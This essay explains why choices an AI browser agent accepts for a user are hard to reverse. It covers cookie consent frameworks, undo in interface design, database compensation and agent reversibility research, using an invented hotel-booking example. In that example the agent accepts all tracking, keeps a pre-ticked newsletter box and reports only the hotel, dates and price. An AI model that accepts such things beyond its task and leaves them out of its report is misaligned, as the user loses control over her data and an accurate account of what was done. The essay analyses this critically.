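# Why it is hard to undo what an AI agent has accepted for a user

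## What happens when an agent accepts something for a user

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that uses a browser, a computer or other software tools to complete a task. A user states a goal in ordinary words, and the agent opens pages, types, clicks and pays until it reaches the goal or gives up. Along the way, it encounters questions that have little to do with the goal. Websites ask for permission to track their visitors, shops ask customers to agree to their terms, and order forms include optional extras that are already ticked. The user is often not there to answer, so the agent does. An agreement, permission or option that the agent says yes to is an accepted choice, and other people and companies may then act on it.

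When an agent accepts something for a user, the acceptance has effects in places that neither of them controls, and undoing it can require several different acts by several parties. By contrast, a text editor can undo the last change with a single command because it holds both the document and a history of the user's changes.

### A hotel booking

In this invented example, a user in Berlin asks a browser agent to book a hotel room in Lisbon for two nights for less than €300 and enter the dates in her calendar. The agent opens a booking site, where a consent banner, the notice that asks a visitor to accept or refuse tracking, covers the search form. The agent clicks "accept all". It compares a few rooms and picks one at €260 with free cancellation until two days before arrival. The checkout page has a pre-ticked box for the site's newsletter. The agent leaves it ticked, pays with the user's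 saved card and adds the stay to her calendar. Then it reports the hotel's name, the dates and the price.

Software gives the language model in an agent of this kind a description of the current page, sometimes with a screenshot. The model chooses an action, such as clicking a particular button, and the software carries it out and sends back a description of the updated page. The description often comes from the Document Object Model, the browser's structured record of the page's text, buttons and form fields, which it builds from the page's code. *Machine-Readable Ads* (2025) tested web agents on a copy of an Austrian newspaper's site, using software that works mainly in this way. The site contained cookie dialogues and paywalls as well as advertisements. A consent banner appears in such a description as a few more lines of text and a few more buttons, one of which lets the agent get to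 the search form.

*UndoBench* (2026), a test of how well agents recover from faults, distinguishes between the response an agent receives after an action and the change the action makes in an outside system, such as a database row or an account balance. The change can happen even if the response never reaches the agent. For example, if the connection drops just after the agent presses "book", the booking site may have recorded the reservation even though the agent sees only an error. A second attempt could then create a second reservation.

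The same separation matters even when nothing fails. After the agent clicks "accept all", it receives a page without a banner. The click's other effects occur elsewhere, and the next page description is unlikely to include them.

### What the consent click sets in motion

Many European consent banners follow the Transparency and Consent Framework, a voluntary standard from the online advertising trade association IAB Europe. IAB Europe's *The Transparency & Consent Framework (TCF) v2.3* lists three groups: publishers, vendors and consent management platforms. Publishers run the websites, vendors use visitors' data for purposes such as advertising and audience measurement, and consent management platforms supply the banners. The framework had 953 vendors and 181 platforms registered at the end of 2025, according to PPC Land's *IAB Europe updates TCF consent rules for multi device fingerprinting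 and CTV*.

Suppose the booking site uses this framework. The click makes the banner software write a consent record, a string of characters called the TC String. *Johnny Can't Revoke Consent Either* (Kancherla, Santos and colleagues, 2025) explains that the string lists the purposes the visitor has allowed and the vendors that may process data for those purposes. The software can keep the string in a cookie, a small piece of text that a site stores in the browser and can read later, or in another part of the browser's storage. Version 2.2 of the framework, which the paper studied, did not specify where to store the string.

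In a dispute between IAB Europe and the Belgian data protection authority over version 2.0, the Court of Appeal of Brussels (2025) described a cookie named euconsent-v2 that the platform places on the user's device. Together, the string and the cookie can be linked to the user's IP address, the number that identifies a device's connection to the internet. The Court of Justice of the European Union had already ruled in Case C-604/22 (2024) that the string, which records what the user allowed, is itself personal data if someone can make that link by reasonable means.

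Vendors then learn of the choice from the string, which their scripts can request from the banner software or which can reach them inside web requests, for example as part of an address. Google says that, for its own products, the platform creates and sends the string and Google's advertising code reads it. Google also applies the framework's rules to bid requests, which offer an advertising space to possible buyers, and to cookie matching, by which two companies establish that their separate identifiers belong to the same browser. According to the Brussels court, companies that represent thousands of advertisers can bid at once, in an automated auction, for the chance to show the visitor an advertisement. The personal data at issue include location, age, search history and recent purchases. Vendors may also set their own tracking cookies, which let them recognise the browser on other sites.

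All this can happen while the agent is reading the list of rooms. Later pages of the booking site load with the same record in place, so vendors can receive the destination and travel dates under a permission the agent gave before typing either. The record can also stay valid after the framework's rules change. When the framework began to require an additional section in new strings on 1 March 2026, IAB Europe let older strings without that section remain valid until users renew or change their choices.

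How much tracking an agent adds by accepting a cookie banner depends on where the user is and how the site behaves without consent. In *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026), a comparison of web tracking across countries, ignoring the banner counts as a refusal in Germany and Spain, but in California it leaves the visitor opted in. In principle, then, the agent's click changes more for a user in Berlin than for one in San Francisco. *Intractable Cookie Crumbs* (2025) cites several earlier studies in which websites set tracking cookies extensively without explicit consent. Aziz and Wilson (2026), in *Why Consent Fails in Practice*, report that the whole process, from the banner to the advertising systems that should honour the choice, frequently fails. On such sites, some of the tracking would have happened anyway, and withdrawing the agent's consent would not end it.

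### Four operations that people call undo

The user might want to reverse more than the consent click. By the end of the task, the agent has left effects in at least seven places, and if she interrupts it earlier, some steps remain.

| Effect of the hotel task | Where it lies | What reversing it would take |
|---|---|---|
| Consent record | The user's browser | Reopening the banner and refusing, so that a new record replaces the old one |
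| Tracking cookies | The user's browser | Deleting them and preventing sites from setting them again |
| Data sent to vendors | The vendors' systems | Telling each vendor, which must then stop using the data and delete them |
| Newsletter subscription | The booking site and any mailing service it uses | Unsubscribing; the user's address may remain on file |
| Room reservation | The booking site and the hotel | Cancelling before the free period ends |
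| Payment of €260 | The user's bank and the booking site | A refund, which is a second payment in the other direction |
| Calendar entry | The user's calendar | Deleting the entry |
| Steps not yet taken | The agent | An order to stop |

Telling an agent to stop prevents further steps but doesn't undo earlier ones. If the user interrupts the agent just after the payment, the room is booked and she is subscribed to a newsletter, but there is no calendar entry. If she interrupts it during the payment, she may have to ask the booking site or her bank whether the money has gone. She could also revoke the agent's authority, for instance by removing its access to her card, but this only blocks later payments and doesn't reverse the one already made.

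To restore something is to return a file, record or setting to its earlier state. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, who classify agents' actions by how far someone can reverse them, set three conditions for doing this exactly:

- A full record of the earlier state exists, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action.
- Whoever does the restoring already has the power to write that state back without another person's help.
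- No outsider has seen, received or acted upon the changed state.

An entry on a private calendar is easy to undo because the user can delete it and leave the slot empty, as it was before. But if a colleague can see the calendar and has moved a meeting because of the Lisbon trip, deleting the entry does not move the meeting back.

Meeting the first condition requires preparation before the action. *CoAgent* (2026), a design for several agents working on the same systems at once, has every tool save the information needed for a reversal immediately before it acts, because the action may destroy that information. The paper gives the example of a deleted database, which nobody can reconstruct without a copy.

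Restoring the user's whole browser to a copy from before the task would remove the consent record and the tracking cookies. But the vendors would keep whatever they had received, and they would not know that she had changed her mind. The booking site would probably show its banner again on the next visit, and the agent might click the same button.

*CoAgent* treats executing a payment, like sending mail to outsiders, as an operation that cannot be reversed at all. The payment can only be compensated, meaning that a further action offsets it, in this case a cancellation with a refund of €260. The user gets her money back, but she may have gone without it for some days, and if she still needs a room, the price may have risen. Waghmare and Sufi point out that the existence of a refund or delete function does not show that all the consequences are limited. The user's undo window closes two days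 before arrival, after which a cancellation may free the room without returning the money. An action is irreversible if nobody can reverse its effects or adequately compensate for them.

A user who withdraws consent tells a website or company that an earlier permission no longer holds, and the result depends on what the recipients then do. Kancherla and colleagues derive several duties from EU law and regulators' guidance. The site must offer a way to withdraw, record the new choice correctly, and inform the third parties it told about the old one. Once informed, the third parties must stop processing the data and, unless they have another lawful ground for keeping it, delete it.

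The industry's own rules cover part of this series. IAB Europe's *FAQ* (2023) on version 2.2 required sites to let users reopen the banner easily, for example from a floating icon or a link at the foot of each page. A banner with a one-click button to accept everything also had to show a one-click button to withdraw everything when reopened. Vendors that run scripts on the page had to install an event listener, code that runs whenever the consent record changes. A vendor that received the string only inside a web request needs another request to learn of the change, and on many sites Kancherla and colleagues measured, no such request followed.

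The order in which the user stops the agent, withdraws consent and deletes her cookies can matter. If she withdraws consent while the agent is still working, it may find another banner on the hotel's own site and accept that one. If she deletes her cookies before withdrawing consent, the site may no longer recognise the browser that gave the old permission. Stopping the agent, then withdrawing consent, then deleting the cookies would avoid both problems, but she would have to know that all three steps are needed.

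### What stands in the way

The agent accepted tracking with one click on a button that appeared over the page and then disappeared. The setting that reverses the choice may be behind a link in the footer or inside a privacy policy, and some of the sites that Kancherla and colleagues visited sent users to their browser settings or asked them to write an email. An agent could look for such a setting if asked, but the request to book a room doesn't include that instruction.

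Saito, Kataiwa and colleagues (2026) observe in *Invisible Consent*, an experiment on how agents answer consent banners, that the option to reverse consent is typically buried in settings, while the task proceeds immediately. If the user had stepped in as soon as the banner closed, she would have had only a consent record and perhaps some early tracking to deal with. A few minutes later, the agent has also paid for a reservation, and her travel plans may have reached companies whose names she does not know. She would now have to withdraw consent and cancel the room separately.

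Delegation adds a third difficulty, which is that the user may not know that anyone made a choice. People who click "accept all" themselves rarely read what they are agreeing to, but they have at least seen a banner. The user in Berlin saw none, and the agent's report gave her only a hotel, two dates and a price. Saito and colleagues call this invisible consent, because the user neither observes the decision nor takes part in it, even where a log of the agent's browsing would show the click. An agent could list every such choice in its report, but a long list would leave the user with some of the reading she had delegated. Without a list, she will probably notice the newsletter when the first issue arrives. She will get no such sign of the tracking, so she has no reason to look for the withdrawal setting, however easy it is to use.

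## What interface design teaches about reversible actions

The user in Berlin can't reverse a choice she never noticed. The designers who made undo a standard command were thinking of someone at a keyboard who makes a mistake, sees it on the screen and wants to reverse it. Their reasons for the command and the way it works both assume such a user.

### Why designers wanted undo

In the early 1980s many people edited text one line at a time by typing commands, and had to ask the computer to display the result. In *Direct Manipulation* (1983), Shneiderman looked for what users' best-loved systems had in common. His examples included full-screen text editors, the VisiCalc spreadsheet and video games. In all of them people acted on a visible object through rapid, small, reversible operations whose effect appeared at once. An undo command was one way to make an operation reversible. Another was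 to give it a natural inverse, so that a player who had moved a spaceship too far left could move it right. Shneiderman argued that easy reversal makes people less anxious about making mistakes or destroying a file.

Shneiderman's evidence was mostly what enthusiastic users told him and what he observed. He also cited a finding that people took half as long with full-screen editors as with line editors, but the two kinds of editor differ in many ways besides undo, so the finding doesn't show how much undo contributed. He himself called for empirical tests.

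In *User Recovery and Reversal in Interactive Systems*, Archer, Conway and Schneider (1984) treat a session as a script, a list of commands that the user writes and the computer carries out. They define undoing a command as editing the script, and the result should be the same as if the command had never run. *Reflections on Undo* (1996) counts this among the most influential models of undo.

In *Enhancing the Explanatory Power of Usability Heuristics* (1994), Nielsen examined which published heuristics, or rules of thumb for judging an interface, best explained the problems people had met in practice. He recalls in *How I Developed the 10 Usability Heuristics* that he collected 249 usability problems from 11 projects and used factor analysis, a statistical method, to group explanations that tended to apply to the same problems. One of the resulting heuristics was "user control and freedom".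 According to Princeton University's *Heuristics explained*, users often choose functions by mistake, so they need a clearly marked "emergency exit", and systems should support undo and redo.

This ties the principle to problems in real products, which Shneiderman's interviews could not do, but it doesn't show how many of those problems an undo command would have solved. Leaving an unwanted screen also doesn't necessarily reverse an action. A user who leaves the booking site's confirmation page still has the room booked.

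Jef Raskin, who created the Macintosh project at Apple, argued that software should offer undo instead of warnings. Salon's *Undo me!* (2000), a review of his book *The Humane Interface*, explains that people who see "Are you sure?" often enough click OK out of habit, so the question delays them without preventing mistakes. The reviewer had lost the minutes of a board meeting this way. While trying to send them to a colleague's device, the reviewer picked "Delete Memo" from the menu, misread the confirmation box and clicked OK.

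Making the warning harder to dismiss doesn't help much, according to Raskin's son Aza in List Apart's *Never Use a Warning When you Mean Undo*. The game Guild Wars makes players type a character's name before they can delete it, and he argues that the typing takes up attention that should go to the decision. Both Raskins would rather the program carry out the action and let people undo it. According to the review, Jef Raskin drew on nearly 30 years of research into how people work with machines, while his son's article relies on examples from products. Neither text gives figures for how many mistakes each design prevents.

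Replacing warnings with undo also requires an undo that works. One reader of A List Apart had just deleted a phone contact without a warning or any way to undo it, and would have welcomed the warning. Others raised the cost of keeping deleted data and the privacy of people who want their data gone. In *To Confirm is Useless, to Undo Divine* (2005), a column for programmers, Platt calls for abolishing confirmation boxes everywhere. That seems too strong for a non-refundable payment, where the only alternative to a flawed warning is no protection at all.

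### How a program takes an action back

A program with undo keeps a history of the user's commands and a way to reverse each one. Sometimes it can perform the inverse operation. If the user moved a picture three centimetres to the right, the program moves it three centimetres to the left. Deleting a paragraph has no such inverse, so the program must save the text beforehand. A program can also save the whole document after every command, which is simple but wasteful, or save only the original document and rerun every command except the last.

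Most programs offer linear undo, which reverses the user's commands one at a time, starting with the latest. Each reversal therefore happens in exactly the state that the command left behind. Redo restores the undone commands in order, but the program usually discards them once the user does something new. But with linear undo, the user can't reverse an early mistake without also reversing everything she did after it.

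Selective undo removes one chosen command and keeps the rest, which is harder than it sounds. Suppose a user enters €260 for a hotel in a budget, adds a 10% service fee to get €286, and then adds €20 of city tax to get €306. She then learns that the hotel charges no service fee and wants to undo only that step.

- With linear undo she must remove the tax as well. The total returns to €260, and she adds the tax again to get €280.
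- If the program replays her script without the fee, it also arrives at €280.
- If the program applies the inverse of the fee to the current total, it divides €306 by 1.1 and gets €278.18. This is wrong, because the division has shrunk the tax too.

In *A Selective Undo Mechanism for Graphical User Interfaces Based on Command Objects*, Thomas Berlage (1994) proposed reversing the chosen command in the current state, if that has a sensible meaning there, and adding the reversal to the history as a new command. This works well when commands don't affect each other, for example when the user recolours one shape and then moves another. Replaying the command history without the undone command is difficult when later commands depend on it. If one command created a table and the next typed a number into it, removing the first leaves nowhere to put the number. The program then has to refuse the request,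 remove both commands or guess.

An agent's steps depend on each other in the same way. The consent click uncovered the search form, the agent used the form to find the room, and it then put the room's dates in the calendar. The user may want to keep everything from the task except the tracking, but no program can replay the session on the booking site without the consent click.

Undo also reverses only the changes that programmers chose to record. Salon reports that users of the Palm device that lost the reviewer's minutes could undo changes to a memo's text but not the deletion of a memo. In Microsoft Word, undoing a cut put the sentence back in the document but did not restore the clipboard's earlier contents, so a later paste produced the wrong text. According to *Reflections on Undo*, applications interpret undo so differently that no common definition exists.

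### Whose last action?

Abowd and Dix (1992), in *Giving undo attention*, studied undo in editors that let several people change the same text at once. They point out that earlier formal models covered only a single user. With two people, "undo the last action" has two meanings. Suppose the user adds the Lisbon trip to a shared calendar and a colleague then moves a meeting. A global undo would reverse the latest action by anyone and move the meeting back, which the user probably doesn't want. A local undo would reverse the user's own last action and remove the trip. It has to be selective, because that action is no longer the latest in the shared history.

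Prakash and Knister built local undo into DistEdit, a toolkit for group text editors, and described it in *A Framework for Undoing Actions in Collaborative Systems* (1994). Each user can reverse her own changes, but a conflict with another user's operation may prevent it. A reader of A List Apart described such a case in a shared editor, where someone accidentally deletes a passage that others wrote, and another person may have typed in the same place before anyone tries to restore it.

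An agent is one more participant, but it often works under the user's name. If it enters the trip through her account, the calendar's history may list the entry as hers. If she then corrects a typo in another entry and presses undo, the typo comes back and the trip stays. To let her undo only the agent's changes, the calendar would have to record the agent as a separate author.

A user may not want to reverse an agent's action at all. *Point of no Undo* (Rossmy, Terzimehić and colleagues, 2023) draws on Abowd and Dix's distinction between backward recovery, in which people retrace their steps and reverse the effects, and forward recovery, in which they look for a new way to reach their original goal from where they are. If the agent has booked the wrong weekend, asking the hotel to change the dates is forward recovery. It may cost less than cancelling and booking again, but an undo button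 wouldn't offer it.

### Asking, holding or acting at once

Designers can let the user stop or reverse the hotel booking in three ways. The agent can show the hotel, dates and price and wait for the user's approval before booking. It can hold the payment for a short undo window, much as some mail programs delay sending a message. In those programs, "undo" works only until the message is sent. Or the agent can pay at once and leave the user to cancel later.

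Suppose 100 users ask for a booking and the agent gets the dates wrong for ten of them. If the agent asks for confirmation first, five of the ten read the dates and stop it, and the other five approve the booking. If it doesn't ask, four notice within a minute because they are watching, three more within an hour when they read the agent's report, and the last three a week before the trip. These invented numbers illustrate the trade-off between stopping errors before the booking and relying on users to notice them afterward.

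| Design | Wrong bookings stopped before payment | What the other 90 users put up with |
|---|---|---|
| Ask first | 5 of 10 | A question, and a wait until they answer it |
| Hold for a minute | 4 of 10 | A minute's delay |
| Hold for an hour | 7 of 10 | An hour's delay, during which the room may go |
| Act at once | 0 of 10 | Nothing |

If the hotel refunds cancellations until two days before arrival, acting at once is the best of these designs. All ten users notice in time to get their €260 back, and the other 90 lose nothing. If the rate is non-refundable, acting at once saves nobody and the hour's hold saves the most. A hold helps only people who notice the mistake before the hold ends, and it is worth the delay mainly when they can't cheaply reverse the action later.

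One reader of A List Apart says people who destroy their own work almost always realise it within a second or two, and suggests that programs delay each deletion until the user gives the next command. That may be long enough for someone typing, but an agent gives its next command within seconds, whether or not the user has looked. An agent's undo window would do more good if it started when the user opened the report rather than when the agent clicked. The wait could then be long, though, and another reader objected that even delaying email would annoy people with urgent messages.

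The same readers also suggest collecting changes, as in a shopping basket, and carrying them out together at the end. An agent could prepare the calendar entry, the room booking and the newsletter choice and show them all on one page. The calendar entry can wait, but the booking site may sell the room to someone else in the meantime. The consent click can't go into the basket because the agent has to deal with the banner before it can see any rooms.

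Holding that click would stop the task, and vendors may already have received data by the time someone undoes it. The agent could instead refuse tracking on any site that works without it. A user who does want the tracking can accept it later and will have lost little.

### What delegation takes away

Classic undo assumes that the person who presses the button also performed the action, so she knows roughly what she was doing. The user in Berlin wrote one sentence, and the agent turned it into dozens of clicks. One press of undo could reasonably take back the last click, the payment or the whole trip. *Reflections on Undo* notes that the size of the step causes problems even in ordinary programs. The problem is worse with an agent, because single clicks mean little to the user and undoing the whole task would lose her a room she wants to keep.

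The second assumption is that the user saw the result. Salon describes a man who accidentally changed the year of a credit card charge from 1999 to 1909 in Quicken, a household accounts program that had no undo. He spent several hours finding out why the transaction had disappeared. An undo command would have helped him even though he didn't know what he had changed, because the mistake was his last change. Linear undo lets people who react quickly reverse a mistake without diagnosing it. An agent's user loses that advantage because, by the time she suspects something, the mistake lies many steps back and she has to work out which step it was.

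Classic undo also needs a single program with a single history, but the services used in the hotel task don't share a history. The browser's back button returns to an earlier page but doesn't reverse what the agent submitted. The agent's log could list every step in order, but an entry such as "clicked accept all" includes neither the action that would reverse the step nor the state before it. Somebody still has to find out how to reverse each step in the service where it happened or, if that isn't possible, offset its effects with a new action, which database designers call a compensating transaction.

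### Designing for agents

In *Designing For Agentic AI* (2026), Yocco gives product designers advice that addresses some of these gaps. Before an agent does anything that is irreversible, spends any money or shares information with others, it should show its plan and let the user accept it, edit it or take over. Afterwards, a chronological log should list everything the agent did, with an undo button for each action that can be undone and a stated time limit, such as 15 minutes, if that option expires. This log separates the agent's actions from the user's and shows her results she would otherwise miss.

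An undo button doesn't by itself enable the agent to reverse anything. In one of Yocco's examples, an agent tells a traveller that it has rebooked a cancelled flight and offers a button labelled "Undo this Action". The airline has cancelled the original flight, so at best the button cancels the replacement and leaves the traveller with no flight.

The Raskins' objection also applies to the rule about previews. Accepting tracking shares information with other companies, so a literal reading would require a preview for every consent banner. Yocco's target is for users to accept more than 85% of the plans they see without editing them, but people who accept that often have little reason to keep reading. That target and the advice to switch off automation for a task if users undo more than 5% of the agent's actions are benchmarks that designers should adjust to their own risks, not research results.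 The 5% figure could mislead for consent clicks, because a low undo rate could mean either that users are content or that they never opened the log and so didn't notice what the agent had accepted.

Rossmy and colleagues question whether designers should always make actions reversible. They argue that undo can hide a loss. For example, someone who takes back a like on social media sees it disappear, although both the like and its removal remain valuable information for the company. Their prototype SocialShredder made the loss visible. Sixteen people browsed a mock-up image feed, and in one condition each like made a shredder cut further into a Polaroid photo of the participant. The median number of likes was 2.5 with the shredder and 27.5 without it, and 15 of the 16 said they had thought longer before liking something. In a second prototype, 20 people made music by dropping coloured chips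 into a grid. When they couldn't take the chips out again, six described the work as more thoughtful, and only two rejected the idea completely.

The samples were small and came from the experimenter's own circle and a university mailing list. The shredder was also loud and destroyed something personal, and no condition tested an equally unpleasant penalty that people could reverse. Irreversibility may therefore account for only part of the difference in likes.

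The effect also depends on a person hesitating before acting. When an agent clicks for the user, she has no moment to hesitate unless the designer creates one. In the hotel task, the designer could add the last day for a refund to the payment preview or, if the rate is non-refundable, a warning that she won't get her money back.

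## Which actions can be undone once they leave the program

A user can change a calendar entry that an agent made, because the entry is the user's own record. But once the agent has paid for a room, the booking is recorded in the booking site's database, and the user can only ask the site to change it. Database researchers studied both situations long before AI agents existed.

### Before and after the commit

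Databases group related changes into a transaction, so that either all of them take effect or none do. Suppose a bank moves €260 from the user's account to the booking site's account. The database lowers one balance and raises the other, and it writes the old and new values of each in a log. If the computer fails between the two changes, the database uses the log to restore the first balance. Once both changes are complete, the database commits the transaction and can no longer cancel it.

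Gray (1981), in *The Transaction Concept*, traced the idea of a transaction to contract law, where the parties negotiate freely until they make a binding deal. Once a transaction commits, only a compensating transaction can alter its effects. For example, an employer who has underpaid someone pays the difference, and the books show both payments.

Cancelling before the commit works because the database hides unfinished changes. If the booking site could spend the €260 on a supplier before the transfer committed, cancelling the transfer would also mean cancelling the payment to the supplier, which might already have committed.

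Gray uses the term "real actions" for actions that nobody can take back, such as a cash dispenser paying out notes. In an interview with Dr. Dobb's, a programmers' magazine, he contrasted them with edits in a word processor. A hole drilled in metal has no old value to put back. The database can only postpone a real action, by noting it in the log and carrying it out when the transaction commits.

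### Why a trip is not one transaction

Gray's example of where this breaks down is a travel agency that books with airlines, car rental companies and hotels for a customer who then cancels. To the customer the trip is a single transaction, but each booking is a finished transaction at the company that accepted it, so the agency has to compensate by cancelling each one. Gray proposed that every booking should return the details of its compensating transaction, and that the agency should keep these in a log its users can read. If all else failed, the compensation could be a message asking a human for help.

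The companies could instead commit together. In the two-phase commit protocol, a coordinator asks all participants whether they are ready, and those who agree can no longer back out on their own. For the Lisbon trip, the hotel would have to hold the room until the user had read the agent's report. The bank and airline transactions Gray knew lasted a second or two. He expected thousands of transactions lasting days or weeks to block each other if each kept its records locked.

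*SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) therefore splits a long transaction into a sequence of short ones, so that other people's transactions can run in between. The database system guarantees that either the whole sequence finishes or compensating transactions amend the part that ran. In the hotel task, "book the room" would come with "cancel the booking", and "add the calendar entry" with "delete the entry". If the calendar rejected the entry, the system would cancel the booking.

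No step failed in the hotel task, though, and the user may object only later. Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990), in *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, call such a transaction "committed erroneously", meaning that the system had no reason to reject it and the reason to regret it came from outside the system. They extend compensation to this case, but promise only a consistent state, which may differ from the state that would exist if the transaction had never happened.

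The paper's example is a customer who returns goods to a shop. After the sale, the shop may have ordered new stock and added the customer to its mailing list. The shop's policy determines whether the return cancels the stock order, removes the customer from the list, and brings a refund or only store credit. Likewise, cancelling the room in Lisbon could return the €260 but leave the newsletter subscription in place, unless the booking site had decided that a cancellation should also end the subscription.

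### When people have already read what changes

*Undo for Operators* (Brown and Patterson, 2003) describes an email server with built-in undo. An administrator's mistake on such a server, such as a badly configured spam filter, can damage many people's mail. To undo the damage, the administrator restores the whole server to an earlier copy and fixes the mistake. The software then repeats the requests users have made since that copy, such as "delete this message", rather than restoring their old results, because the mistake may have affected those results.

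By then, people have read their mail, and the repaired filter may remove a message that someone saw that morning. The software therefore records what it showed each user, mostly as short digital fingerprints, and compares this record with what the replay produces. Differences that nobody saw need no action, and Brown and Patterson welcome them as the benefit of the repair. If a message changes or disappears after a user has seen it, the software puts a note in her mailbox explaining the change and apologising. If she deleted a message because of what it said and the text has since changed, her reason may no longer hold, so the software can cancel the deletion and let her decide again.

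When the mail server rejects a message, it immediately notifies the sender that delivery has failed but that it will keep trying. It holds back the final failure notice, typically for four hours, so the administrator can correct the fault and deliver the message as if nothing had happened. After the final notice, the software won't deliver the message even if it could, because the sender may have already reacted, for example by telephoning instead.

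Brown and Patterson measured speed and storage under a simulated load of 10,000 users, and restoring the server to an earlier copy took just under ten minutes. They did not test whether people accept the explanatory notes, but expected them to because users already tolerate virus filters that replace messages with a notice. They also left out the recall of mail already sent across the Internet, which is closer to the case of the user in Berlin, who can send the hotel an explanation but can't restore its server to an earlier copy.

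### Four classes of agent action

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) applies compensation to AI agents whose users change their minds during a task. It separates what the agent knows from the state of the world. The agent's knowledge consists of its instructions, what it has read and what it has concluded, and software can always restore an earlier version by deleting the later text. The state of the world includes everything the agent has changed outside itself, and only some of those changes can be undone. But deleting the later text may erase the agent's only record of what it accepted. A separate log, like the one Gray wanted for the travel agency, would preserve that record.

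They sort actions into four classes by their effect on the world:

- **Idempotent (I):** The action changes nothing, so there is nothing to undo. Examples are reading a file and fetching a web page.
- **Reversible (R):** An exact inverse exists, and running it after the action leaves the world as it was. Deleting a newly created file is an example.
- **Compensable (K):** No exact inverse exists, but a further action can produce a state that is acceptable under the new request. An agent can send a correction after a wrong email or cancel a ticket for a fee.
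- **Irreversible (X):** No compensation exists, or its cost is prohibitive. Their examples are a settled payment and the deletion of unique data without a backup.

Programmers usually call an action idempotent if running it twice has the same effect as running it once. Ticking a box would qualify, even though it changes something the first time. Zhai and colleagues use the word more narrowly.

The paper's central claim is that when an earlier action conflicts with the user's new request, the consequences depend on the action's class. An idempotent action requires no correction, and a reversible one can be undone with one inverse action. A compensable action causes a loss that no planning method can avoid, and an irreversible one makes it impossible to satisfy the new request fully. The proof only applies the definitions of these classes, so a designer can't use it to determine which class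 a real action belongs to. The claim also covers only what happens after the action. A more capable model might have asked about the dates before sending an email, even though it can't unsend the email afterward.

### How many costly actions to expect

The reversibility ratio, written ρ, is the share of an agent's tools that are idempotent or reversible. If an agent has ten tools and only the payment tool is compensable or irreversible, its ratio is 9/10, or 0.9. According to Zhai and colleagues, a run of n actions can be expected to contain at least (1 − ρ) × n actions that carry an unavoidable cost. For 50 actions and a ratio of 0.9:

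(1 − 0.9) × 50 = 5

This bound is stated without proof and depends on an unstated assumption. The ratio counts tools, but a run consists of calls. The bound holds only if the agent calls its costly tools at least as often as their share of the toolset, which here means at least once in ten actions on average. An agent that reads 49 pages and pays once takes one costly action. If its one costly tool sends email instead, and it sends 40 messages, it takes 40 costly actions with the same ratio of 0.9. Five is also only an average. If every action had an independent one-in-ten chance of being costly, about one 50-action run in 200 would contain no costly action.

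One of the paper's test scenarios, a 15-step event-planning task, doesn't fit the bound. The first eight steps are idempotent or reversible, so a run that follows the plan has at most seven costly actions, but the formula gives more than 11 for the version with a ratio of 0.25.

Even a correct count would be an upper limit on how many actions cause the user a problem, because an action causes one only when it conflicts with her new request. If two of the five conflict with it, only those two cause a problem.

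The ratio is hard to calculate for a browser agent. Its tools include clicking, typing and scrolling, and the same click tool can open a photo of the room, accept tracking or pay €260. A designer would have to classify each click by what the button does on that page, which nobody knows before the task begins.

### Going back to the first conflict

Zhai and colleagues also propose the Revision Absorber, a method for handling a changed request. It searches the agent's past actions for the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new request. It then reverses or compensates for that action and everything after it, and the agent makes a new plan from there.

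Tests of the Absorber used simulated tools for planning an event, arranging travel and publishing a report. Right after the agent's first costly action, the software delivered a new instruction that contradicted that action, and another language model graded the results from 1 to 5. With DeepSeek-V3 as the agent, the Absorber scored 3.07 and discarded 0.78 finished actions per run, while undoing everything and starting again scored 3.17 and discarded 11.41. An agent that knew the final request from the start scored 3.79, so a late change lowered quality under either method.

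The Absorber's score fell from 3.70 at a ratio of 1 to 2.92 at a ratio of 0.25, which fits the theory. However, at ratios of 0.5 and 0.25, an agent that read the new instruction and carried on without compensating anything scored at least as well. The experiment gives stronger evidence for the reduction in discarded work than for the value of compensation.

The method handles the hotel task badly if the user says after the payment that she wants to refuse tracking. Her request conflicts with the consent click near the start of the task. If the designer has classed the click as compensable or irreversible, the Absorber goes back to it and cancels the room on the way, so the agent has to book again, perhaps at a higher price. If the designer has classed it as a reversible setting, the search skips it, and the consent stays in place unless the agent's new plan happens to deal with it. The proof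 that the method is optimal compares only points to which the agent could return the whole sequence, so it doesn't cover selective undo, such as withdrawing consent while keeping the room.

### Classifying the hotel task

Applying the four classes to the effects that the agent has already left gives the following result.

| Effect | Class | What limits the reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Consent record in the browser | Reversible | Vendors may hold copies of the old record |
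| Tracking cookies | Reversible | Deleting them leaves the identifiers in the vendors' databases |
| Data sent to vendors | Irreversible as a disclosure | Deletion prevents later use only |
| Newsletter subscription | Compensable | Unsubscribing stops later issues, but the site may keep the address |
| Room reservation | Compensable | The free period ends two days before arrival |
| Payment of €260 | Compensable | The refund depends on the booking site's terms |
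| Calendar entry | Reversible while private | Once a colleague has moved a meeting, someone has to move it back |

Several of these classes depend on the date or on other people. Zhai and colleagues list a settled payment as irreversible, and this payment is compensable only until the free cancellation period ends.

The data sent to vendors are the hardest case. A vendor can delete its copy, which prevents later use. But no later step can undo the vendor's having learned that someone using this browser wants a room in Lisbon on certain dates, and deletion doesn't recall the bids it has made or the data it has passed on. Whether deletion counts as compensation depends on what the user minds. It may be enough if she dislikes advertising, but it comes too late if she wanted to keep the trip secret and a colleague has already seen hotel advertisements for Lisbon on her screen.

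None of the four classes is specifically for disclosure. Fetching a web page counts as changing nothing, yet loading the list of rooms can send the destination and dates to vendors. An agent that only reads pages would have a perfect ratio of 1, however much information it disclosed. In *What If AI Agents Had an Undo Button on Every API?*, the blogger miclchen proposes recording leaked information separately from whether an action is reversible. For instance, someone can cancel a calendar invitation, but the recipient may have already read its title. Miclchen also warns that an agent's search queries can reveal what its user intends, but would still let the agent send them without review.

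### Changing the tools

According to Zhai and colleagues, only different tools or workflows can reduce the unavoidable losses. Services could add functions that compensate for earlier actions, designers could make actions reversible by default, and agents could leave irreversible steps until last. Leaving those steps until last resembles Gray's rule for real actions, and the email server's four-hour delay is a working example.

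miclchen describes how this might work for agents that call services directly, through the interfaces those services offer to programs. A layer of software between the agent and the services lets it read freely. Emails become drafts, deleted files go to a bin and calendar events remain tentative until a reviewer approves them. Purchases, permanent deletions and changes to access rights wait for a person's explicit approval.

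In the post's example, a recruiting agent prepares eight replies to candidates, three interview appointments, five changes to candidates' records and a message to the hiring manager. These 17 actions wait in one queue, and the deletion of a withdrawn candidate's file waits separately. miclchen estimates that a person could review an hour of such work in three to five minutes. This is a guess about skimming a well-designed page, and someone who skims 17 items may miss a wrong date.

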